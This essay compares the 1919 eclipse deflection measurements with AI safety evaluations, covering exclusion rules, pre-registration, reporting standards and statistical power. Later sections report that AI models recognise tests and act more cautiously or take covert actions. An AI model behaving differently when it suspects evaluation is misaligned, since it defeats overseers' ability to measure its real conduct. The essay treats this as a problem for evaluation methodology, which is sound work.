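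A sensitivity analysis recomputes the result under other reasonable choices. It is more convincing if the evaluator lists those choices in advance, because choices made after seeing the results can themselves be selective. Critics of pre-registration object that any single plan is arbitrary when thousands would be defensible. Vaccaro replies that researchers can register a set of plans, along with the rule for combining the results. That is a good answer, but it takes a lot of work. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance and planned between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations, but ran 18 in his main analysis and 384 in an exploratory one.

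### A rule for the 1919 eclipse

Suppose that in February 1919, a month before the expeditions sailed, Dyson had written a rule about focus: "If the star images on an instrument's eclipse plates are more than twice as wide as those on its test plates from the nights before, we will leave that instrument out of the conclusion, whatever deflection it gives." He could have filed it with the secretary of the Royal Astronomical Society.

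Crommelin and Davidson had good focus on the night of 27 May and had developed all their eclipse plates by 5 June. They could have applied the rule in Brazil, almost three months before anyone measured a Sobral plate. If the images were as bad as their notes suggest, the rule would have excluded the Sobral astrographic before anyone knew that its plates favoured the half deflection. Critics could still have called the rule too strict, but not biased, and Earman and Glymour's complaint about that telescope would have had very little basis.

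The same rule might also have removed the Principe plates. Campbell thought their images were worse than the Sobral ones, though cloud had probably caused the blur and the focus may have been sound. In February, Dyson would have been thinking about faulty lenses and mirrors, so his rule might not have distinguished blur caused by cloud from blur caused by poor focus. The conclusion would then have relied on the 4-inch telescope alone, without support from a second site.

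A rule about scale would have done more harm. Before the eclipse, Eddington planned to work out the scale from the eclipse plates, so he would probably have registered that method. With only five stars on each usable plate, he could have learned almost nothing about the deflection that way, and he would have had to discard the Principe result. The Sobral astrographic plates had plenty of stars and would have passed. Without the focus rule, the astronomers would have been left with 1.98 and 0.93, and they would have had to announce that their telescopes gave conflicting results.

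If the astronomers had instead registered Eddington's later assumption for both astrographic telescopes, that the scale changed only through calculable effects and differences measured at night, the results would have been about 1.61 and 1.52. A rule written in advance would have prevented them from choosing between these methods after seeing the plates. But it would not have shown which method was right, and they would probably have registered the worse one.

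They would also have needed a rule about the auxiliary telescope. Any plan from that February would have named the astrographic lenses as the main instruments, because the 4-inch was an auxiliary. Without a clause such as "if a main instrument fails, the auxiliary at the same site takes its place", Dyson would have had to make the accurate but less impressive report that the main test at Sobral had failed and that his best evidence came from the auxiliary.

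A log of changes would have reduced these problems. Eddington's notebook does not show whether he had already seen a deflection when he changed his method. One line in a "Seen" column would have settled the question. If he had written "no deflection calculated yet", he could have kept the Principe result with almost no loss of credibility.

Excluded plates should be kept even when the exclusion is sound. A focus rule that required discarding the Sobral astrographic plates, rather than just leaving them out of the conclusion, would have made the 1979 remeasurement impossible.

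### What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is the most specific of the current proposals about interpretation. At minimum, a developer's report must state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer that truthfully reports that it did not do so still gets full credit, because STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests rather than how well it designs them.

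In the standard's sample answer, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the AI model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One is that attackers get past the safeguards in at least 40 percent of attempts. This makes it difficult to change the threshold later, but the developer can still choose which runs to count. The standard's checklist includes an item for the number of runs used in the statistics, but none for the number left out. A developer could set the 40 percent threshold in advance, drop successful attacks until the rate fell to 38 percent, and still satisfy the checklist.

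Vaccaro's template comes closer to an exclusion rule. Researchers must specify in advance whether they will leave out malformed, refused or filtered answers, try again, fill in an estimate, or count them as a separate category. For studies in several stages, the template allows conditional rules, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot model scores above 90 percent. She wrote it for behavioural experiments on AI models, but most of it would suit a safety evaluation. It has no limit on how much researchers may drop and no rule for what should happen if they exceed one.

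Reuel and colleagues include pre-registration in the framework behind their *Evaluation Cards*, but the card itself has no field for it. They leave commitments made before a run, pilot tests and changes during a run to separate registries that a card can link to. Every field is optional because, they argue, evaluators would not adopt a form that demanded information they had never published. The poor record of earlier forms supports this argument, but an evaluator with something to hide can leave the relevant fields blank.

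Kaur proposes pre-registration, better statistical reporting, test questions that an independent body keeps secret, and independent evaluation. Developers would register the kinds of harm they are testing for, the lowest rate they want to be able to detect, how they will choose the prompts, and the criteria for their decision. Kaur's reporting template requires the exact number of harmful results and of independent trials. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both numbers. Readers need both to recompute the score with the dropped runs put back, so this modest requirement may do as much good as the more ambitious ones. Kaur recommends independent evaluation because a better method does not remove a developer's conflict of interest.

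### What the law requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers that sign it agree to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conduct under it, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The European Commission's AI Office can ask to see all of this, including unpublished tests, so an official could discover that a system card had left some of them out.

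The public gets much less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code defines a sound evaluation partly as one without methodological flaws, and suggests ways to show this, such as large samples, blind grading and repeating the test under different conditions. The list of suggestions is not meant to be complete, but it does not include pre-registration. Signatories do have to define in advance, in a general safety framework, what level of risk they will accept.

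CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models, including by demanding information. The code also requires outside evaluation of some models, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI welcomed. An outside evaluator would be a natural custodian for an exclusion rule.

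California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of those risks and the results. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that hid its three most alarming runs might be breaking this law, but one that dropped them for a defensible reason it thought of after seeing the results probably would not be. Like the European code, the law makes developers commit to thresholds beforehand but lets them decide later which runs to compare with those thresholds.

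### Who does this already

No AI developer or government institute seems to have published a pre-registered exclusion rule for the tests it runs before a release. Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and McCaslin and colleagues had to invent their example. Some developers may have filed plans privately with a government institute, but outsiders would know only if a system card mentioned it. The examples of good practice here come from researchers who had no product whose release depended on the result.

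Pre-registration is uncommon in AI research generally. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, AI conferences and journals do not require it, and the NeurIPS workshops on it in 2020 and 2021 attracted few papers. They also cite a survey in which researchers who had pre-registered their work reported more stress and longer projects, but on the whole still recommended it.

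Exclusion rules can make a project longer, which is a serious objection for a developer that has a few weeks, or sometimes days, between the final model and its release. But most of the work comes before that period. A developer can write the rule while the model is still in training and reuse it for the next model with small changes. Applying it means reading logs, which somebody has to do anyway. The delay comes when too many runs fail and the team has to start again. The developer then does not yet know whether the model is dangerous, and a tight schedule makes it more tempting to settle for a convenient score. In their standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how long their safety team had to consider the results before release, which would at least let readers see when the schedule was too short.

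Vaccaro quotes the opposite objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She answers that cheap experiments are the easiest to repeat until one works. Publishing the code is not enough either, because others could rerun the version the researcher chose but would not learn about the versions the researcher abandoned.

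Exploratory testing needs different treatment because testers who probe a model freely for dangerous behaviour cannot list beforehand what they will find, and requiring them to try would defeat the purpose. In psychology, researchers label such findings as exploratory and confirm them in a new study before relying on them. Safety evaluators should not wait that long if the finding is alarming. As Kaur notes, a harmful output that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of it, which no number of harmless answers can disprove. Evaluators should therefore count an unplanned discovery of danger at once, but if they come across an unplanned reason to ignore a danger, they should write it down as a rule and run a new test before relying on it.

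## Why neither the eclipse nor an AI safety evaluation is a single decisive test

A good exclusion rule makes a test easier to trust, but a single test seldom settles a large question. When the astronomers announced their results in November 1919, the evidence on three predictions of general relativity was mixed. The theory accounted for Mercury's orbit, and the eclipse plates showed roughly the bending of light it predicted. But in 1917 Charles St. John of the Mount Wilson Observatory in California had looked for the redshift the theory predicted in the Sun's spectrum and had not found it.

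On the second page of their account, Dyson and colleagues wrote that Einstein's theory would need considerable modifications if St. John's result was final. They claimed to have established only his law of gravitation, the rule for how planets and light move near the Sun. The physicist Ludwik Silberstein disputed even that claim at the joint meeting. In the record that Earman and Glymour quote, he argued that the predicted redshift was at least 40 times the measurement error of the time, and that astronomers could look for it many times a year without waiting for an eclipse. If it stayed unproved, he said, "the whole theory collapses", and the bending of light would need another explanation.

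Silberstein had a good case on the evidence of the time. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a rival theory that predicted the same planetary orbits and bending of light as Einstein's but no redshift, so no eclipse photograph could have decided between the two. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light*, nobody conclusively measured the redshift until the 1960s. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka made the first true measurement in 1960, using gamma rays travelling up and down a tower at Harvard.

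Even the claim that gravity had bent the light needed support beyond the plates. One speaker at the meeting suggested that gas around the Sun had refracted it. Dyson and colleagues calculated that, one solar radius above the surface, the gas would need a refractive index of 1.00000212, about that of air at 1/140 of atmospheric pressure. They thought the gas could not be that dense.

### The 1918 plates that nobody published

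The astronomers of 1919 also lacked a result they should have had, because Campbell, the director of the Lick Observatory, never published the 1918 eclipse plates. Heber Curtis, a Lick astronomer, had taken them on 8 June at Goldendale, in Washington State, with improvised equipment. Lick had left its eclipse instruments in Russia when the war began in 1914, and by the spring of 1918 they had only reached Japan. About five weeks before the eclipse, Campbell gave up on them and borrowed lenses from an observatory in Oakland. Curtis got one plate from each of two cameras through a hole in the clouds.

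War work then kept him away from the plates until about May 1919. The star images were not sharp enough for the usual method, so he divided the stars into an inner and an outer group and compared their average shifts. The difference should have been 0.15 arcseconds for the full deflection and 0.08 for the half. Curtis found 0.05. Campbell told the Royal Astronomical Society on 11 July that this ruled out the larger effect but not the smaller one, a bold statement when the two predictions differed by only 0.07 arcseconds. (*The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* describes the result as no deflection, which goes further than Campbell did.)

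In December 1920, after moving to another observatory, Curtis sent Campbell a draft report. It combined the Goldendale plates with six that Lick astronomers had taken at an eclipse in 1900.

| Measurement | Deflection at the limb (arcseconds) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goldendale plate A, right ascension | 1.55 | 3 |
| Goldendale plate A, declination | 0.53 | 5 |
| Goldendale plate B, right ascension | 1.76 | 3 |
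| Goldendale plate B, declination | 0.22 | 5 |
| Eight measurements of the 1900 plates, declination | −0.12 to 1.13 | 0.5 or 1 each |

The two Goldendale photographs gave a plain average of 0.69 and a weighted average of 0.74. But the average was 1.66 in right ascension, almost Einstein's value, and 0.38 in declination, less than half the Newtonian value. An astronomer who dropped the declinations could have reported a result in Einstein's favor a few months before the British did, and would have had a respectable reason for dropping them. When Campbell found in 1921 that the Goldendale images were doubled, Curtis blamed the wooden mounting, which he thought had shifted "certainly in declination" and probably a little in right ascension.

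The older plates were no better. Kennefick and Crelinsten (2020), in *Early solar eclipse images and tests of relativity*, point out that Curtis compared them with photographs taken 19 years later, in 1919, and that the stars had moved in the meantime. The field was the Hyades, a nearby cluster whose stars move unusually fast across the sky, so he could not tell their own motion from a deflection.

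Curtis still wanted to publish the result "simply as a matter of record", and argued that a frank statement would add to the observatory's reputation. Campbell preferred to keep checking and had the plates measured again. In May 1921 he wrote that he expected to write up the results the following week, but no report appeared. In July 1922 he told Curtis that the original calculations were full of mistakes. Curtis replied that it struck him as "not quite fair" that in two years nobody had told him what the new measurements showed.

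Campbell had sound scientific reasons to hesitate. Curtis's draft gave the weighted average an error of only 0.03 arcseconds, though the individual entries in the table differed by more than 1.5 arcseconds. Anyone who combined that average with the British results by the standard formula would have given it 16 times the weight of the 4-inch telescope's result. But a reader who had the table could have seen immediately that the stated error was far too small.

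Withholding a study is harder to detect than dropping plates from one, because a study that never appears leaves no gap in the record. When Greenwich left three of its 19 astrographic plates out of the results, the numbering still had gaps, so a reader could ask what had happened to plates 13, 14 and 19. Dyson and colleagues also mentioned that Lick had not yet published its final results, so an attentive reader in 1920 knew that results were missing, but not what they were. Most unpublished studies are not mentioned like this, and someone who averages the published ones has no way to correct for the others, even if each published study is sound.

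Rules for excluding runs don't stop an AI developer from choosing which evaluations to publish. A developer could apply an excellent rule to ten evaluations and then publish only the four with reassuring results. To prevent that, outsiders need a list of every evaluation the developer started. Pre-registration would provide this list if the developer registered every evaluation. The developer could keep sensitive details off the list and still reveal that a test took place.

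Scientists can also withhold a result without meaning to mislead anyone. According to the Lick Observatory's history, Campbell would have preferred Newton's more familiar universe, yet he held back a result that counted against Einstein. He may have checked it more closely after the British announcement made it look wrong, but the letters do not prove this.

### How later measurements settled the question

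Campbell made the bending of light the main purpose of Lick's next expedition, to Wallal in Western Australia for the eclipse of 21 September 1922. In a telegram of 12 April 1923, printed in the Einstein Papers, he told Einstein that three pairs of plates, with 62 to 84 stars each, gave values from 1.59 to 1.86 and an average of 1.74. He sent the telegram when five of the six measurements were complete. The published figure was 1.72.

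The table lists the main results from eclipses after 1919. Most of the figures come from *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (Goldoni and Stefanini, 2020), and the last comes from *Gravitational Starlight Deflection Measurements during the 21 August 2017 Total Solar Eclipse* (Bruns, 2018). The older error values may be probable errors, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

| Eclipse | Observers | Deflection (arcseconds) | Stars and conditions |
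|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Lick | 1.72 ± 0.11 | 62 to 84 stars per pair of plates |
| 1922 | Canadian party | 1.42 to 2.16 | 18 stars; the result depended on which ones they used |
| 1929 | Potsdam | 2.24 ± 0.10 | 18 stars |
| 1936 | Japanese party | 1.71 | 8 stars on one plate; one of two comparison plates unreliable |
| 1947 | Van Biesbroeck, in Brazil | 2.01 ± 0.27 | 51 stars, none very close to the Sun |
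| 1952 | Van Biesbroeck, in Sudan | 1.70 ± 0.10 | About ten stars per plate; wind shook the telescope |
| 1973 | Texas and Princeton | 1.66 ± 0.18 | 39 stars; dust in the air |
| 2017 | Bruns, an amateur | 1.75 ± 0.06 | 20 stars on 45 digital images |

If Lick's 0.11 is a probable error, as was usual then, it equals a standard deviation of 0.16, hardly better than the 0.18 of the Sobral 4-inch. The 1922 result mattered more for its independence than its precision. A different team had used different telescopes on a different field of stars, so a fault in the Sobral mirrors could not have produced the same answer in Australia. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody note that Dyson accepted only after 1922 that no hidden systematic error had spoiled his own result. Treschman (2014), in *Early astronomical tests of General Relativity*, argues that historians should therefore emphasize 1922 more than 1919.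 He counts eight parties that attempted the measurement in 1922, and notes that Campbell did not complete his results until 1928.

Later eclipses did little to settle the question. The Potsdam figure of 1929 exceeded Einstein's prediction by almost five times its stated error. By then the theory had such a strong reputation that many people doubted the measurement instead; one of them, quoted in *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025), wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that 1".75 can be wrong." Yet in a 1942 textbook, Peter Bergmann, Einstein's former assistant, still called the numerical agreement between the theory and the eclipse results questionable. The Texas expedition of 1973 had modern emulsions, a temperature-controlled shed and a computer, and hoped for more than 1,000 star images. Dust cut this to about 150, and the uncertainty of the result was no smaller than that of the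 4-inch plates from 1919.

Using equipment that any amateur could buy, Bruns finally reduced the uncertainty to about 3 percent. He photographed calibration fields on both sides of the Sun during totality, much as Davidson had proposed before the 1922 eclipse. He also measured the star images with two computer programs and decided, before finishing the analysis, to report the weighted average. Without that decision, he could have picked whichever result was closer to Einstein's prediction. His result of 1.752 was within 0.001 of the prediction, but the uncertainty was 0.06, so such close agreement was mostly luck.

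By then radio astronomers had long since settled the matter. Some quasars, which are distant and powerful sources of radio waves, pass close to the Sun in the sky every year, and radio telescopes can observe them in daylight. Physicists express the results with a quantity called γ (gamma), which measures how much the Sun's mass curves space:

deflection at the limb = ½ (1 + γ) × 1.75 arcseconds

Einstein's theory requires γ to be 1, while the Newtonian half deflection corresponds to 0. The 4-inch plates of 1919 give 1.26 ± 0.20. By 1975 radio measurements were accurate to about 1 percent, and an analysis of observations up to 2010 gave 0.99992 ± 0.00012. In 2003 physicists found agreement with Einstein to about two parts in 100,000 by timing how much the Sun's gravity delays radio signals to the Cassini spacecraft. *Observations of radio sources near the Sun* (Titov, Lambert and colleagues,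 2019) reports that a single observing session can now measure γ with a formal accuracy better than 0.01 percent.

In an average with the radio data, weighted by precision, the 4-inch result would now count for less than a millionth of the total. Later measurements supply most of the justification for what physicists believe today about light and gravity, so whether Dyson was right to discount the Sobral astrographic makes no difference to those beliefs. It made a great difference to what people believed in 1919. Earman and Glymour note that later eclipses gave varied results, most of them a little high, and that this "mattered very little" because the British announcement had already made the theory's reputation.

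### Chosen thresholds and short-lived models

Einstein's theory predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, a figure nobody could adjust, though critics could still object that the astronomers allowed for only three outcomes. No comparable theory predicts the success rate at which an AI model becomes dangerous, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

Kaur shows how to derive a threshold for approval from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should then approve the model only if the evidence makes "safe" at least 100 times as likely as "unsafe". If "unsafe" means a harmful answer to 1 percent of prompts and "safe" means half that rate, a test of 915 prompts with no harmful answers is enough. With a ratio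 of ten, 458 prompts would be enough. The arithmetic is exact, but reasonable people will choose different ratios because the choice is a judgement about how much harm to risk.

Thresholds also make small exclusions matter more. The full and half deflections were 0.88 arcseconds apart, about five times the standard deviation of the 4-inch result. The seven individual 4-inch plates had a scatter of 0.33 arcseconds, so leaving out a plate 0.66 from the average would have moved the average by only 0.11. In the invented cyberattack test, the model succeeded in 37 of 190 runs, or 19.5 percent, and one more success would have taken it to the 20 percent threshold. When a score is that close, a developer can change the verdict by excluding a single run. Fixing the threshold in advance gives little protection against this unless the developer also fixes the exclusion rules in advance.

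The eclipse astronomers also had the advantage that the Sun's gravity stayed the same. If Dyson had been wrong in 1919, Campbell could have corrected him in 1922. But AI developers replace their models within months. *The Evaluation Differential* (May 2026) discusses a March incident report about Claude Opus 4.6 and already cites the system card for its successor, Opus 4.7. By the time an outside team repeats a test, many users may have moved to a model the test did not cover. A remeasurement after 60 years, like the one at Greenwich, would come far too late to prevent harm. The public therefore has to rely much more on the first report and its account of what the developer left out.

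The astronomers had about five minutes of darkness and no second chance, but AI evaluators can rerun the same tasks on an old version of a model as often as they like, as long as the developer keeps it. Keeping that version, the tasks and the transcripts of every run is the equivalent of keeping the glass plates.

### When the model can recognise the test

The Sun's heat could spoil the Sobral mirror, but starlight follows the same path whether or not anybody photographs it. An AI model, by contrast, may recognise that it is in a test and act differently. In the incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being evaluated while working through BrowseComp, a test of web research, and named the test.

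It is still unclear whether models look safer than they are because they suspect they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some in a single chat reply and some in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. When the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed that it suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes, compared with 39 percent of other episodes. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. If the suspicion caused the caution, tests of this kind understate how often the models would act unsafely in real use. But a flagrantly dangerous task may both look more like a test and give the model more reason to refuse, which could produce the same gap even if suspicion had no effect.

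The researchers concluded that awareness of being evaluated did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

Experiments that directly change a model's reasoning have also given conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which this had at most a small effect on their answers. Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats counts like this as a lower bound, because a model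 can notice a test without writing that it has.

An evaluator cannot solve this with more runs. If a model behaves cautiously whenever it recognises a test, every run will show the same caution. Kaur argues mathematically that when all the results depend on one policy that the model adopts on recognising the test, the evaluator can never learn more from them than that policy reveals. An error in a telescope's scale similarly shifts every plate together. The astronomers could look for a scale error by photographing a second field of stars, but AI evaluators have no equally simple check. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity so that the model stops treating the situation as a test, but most outsiders lack the access this requires.

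Sometimes the honest course is to report no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The developer's document reported that the evaluator had declined and why, whereas Lick gave readers in the 1920s no such notice.

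### What a clean result shows

Before the eclipse, Eddington wrote that "a null result is not necessarily a failure," in an article quoted in *Not Only Because of Theory*. This was true of his own experiment, because the 4-inch telescope was sensitive enough to detect the deflection Einstein predicted. If its plates had shown no deflection, the result would have been almost ten standard deviations below the prediction, which would have been strong evidence against the theory.

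A safety test that finds nothing may be much weaker evidence if the danger is rare. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. The third column shows how much a clean result should lower the odds that the model has the stated harm rate rather than half of it. The first and last columns of figures come from Kaur, and the middle one follows from the same formula.

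| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Odds of this rate against half of it fall by a factor of | Prompts needed for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1.03 | 46,049 |

A clean result is good evidence that a model does not produce a fairly common harm, so people who call safety benchmarks worthless are wrong. But it is almost worthless as evidence against a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. A model with that harm rate would pass the test 95 times out of 100, yet produce about 100 harmful answers for every million such prompts from users.

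A developer can always state an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce none, the limit is 0.57 percent, and one harmful answer would raise it to about 0.9 percent. Leaving out one bad run can therefore make a result that calls for investigation look clean, so exclusions deserve the closest attention when the published number of harmful answers is zero.

The 0.57 percent limit assumes that the prompts are independent, which most tests can't support. Benchmark authors often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the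 benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users. Prompts from determined attackers may differ in other ways, and no large public collection of them seems to exist.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur supposes that a red team has a 90 percent chance of getting a dangerous answer from an unsafe model and a 10 percent chance with an acceptable one. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean answers to lower the odds as much for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team would succeed against an acceptable model 85 percent of the time, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5 when it fails.

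To use this reasoning, the evaluator has to know how often the team succeeds against a dangerous model. Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the team's success rate against them. Without that rate, readers cannot tell whether the testers found nothing because the model was safe or because they used the wrong method.

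### Who has something to lose

Dyson would not have lost money by announcing the half deflection. He had a reputation to protect, and Eddington believed in relativity, but any of the three outcomes would have been worth publishing. By contrast, an AI developer that reports a dangerous result may have to postpone a product.

This affects the choice of threshold as well as the choice of runs. In Kaur's calculation, the required evidence depends on the ratio of the harm from releasing an unsafe model to the loss from delay. The developer bears the loss from delay, while other people may bear much of the harm, so a developer that sets the ratio alone has a reason to set it too low. The eclipse astronomers had no such incentive. Kennefick can defend Dyson partly by showing that he doubted the theory his decision favoured, but readers of a system card can seldom show that the person who decided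 which runs to count doubted the conclusion those runs supported.

The unwelcome result from the American plates also had an advocate in Curtis, who disliked relativity, had measured the plates himself and pressed Campbell to publish. He failed because Campbell controlled the data. An employee who thinks an alarming evaluation should appear in a system card is in a similar position, and also risks losing their job. An outside evaluator with its own copy of the results and the right to publish them would have more power than Curtis had.

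### What survives of the comparison

A critic could conclude that AI developers can learn nothing from the eclipse test. The astronomers measured a constant of nature against an exact prediction, and other people repeated the work for a century. Evaluators test a changing product against a threshold that people chose, and the product may detect that it is being tested.

These differences affect what a result means, but readers need the same information to check it in either case: how many results the testers collected, which ones they left out and why, and what the answer would have been with those results included. Dropping three bad results out of ten distorts an average in the same way whether the results are star positions or attempted cyberattacks. Most of the differences make disclosure more important for AI, because nobody can count on a later test to correct the first report, as a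 later eclipse could.

Greenwich and Campbell's Lick Observatory allow a fair comparison of the value of disclosure. Both had blurred plates that seemed to count against Einstein and a physical reason to distrust them, but only Greenwich published the measurements. Critics and defenders of Dyson's decision can therefore argue from the same figures, while Campbell's decision is known only from private letters.

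The eclipse does not illustrate some limits of disclosure well. Even with a complete list of excluded runs, readers cannot tell whether a model behaved differently because it recognised the test, or whether 520 prompts were enough to find a danger that appears once in 10,000. Evaluators have to investigate those questions separately.
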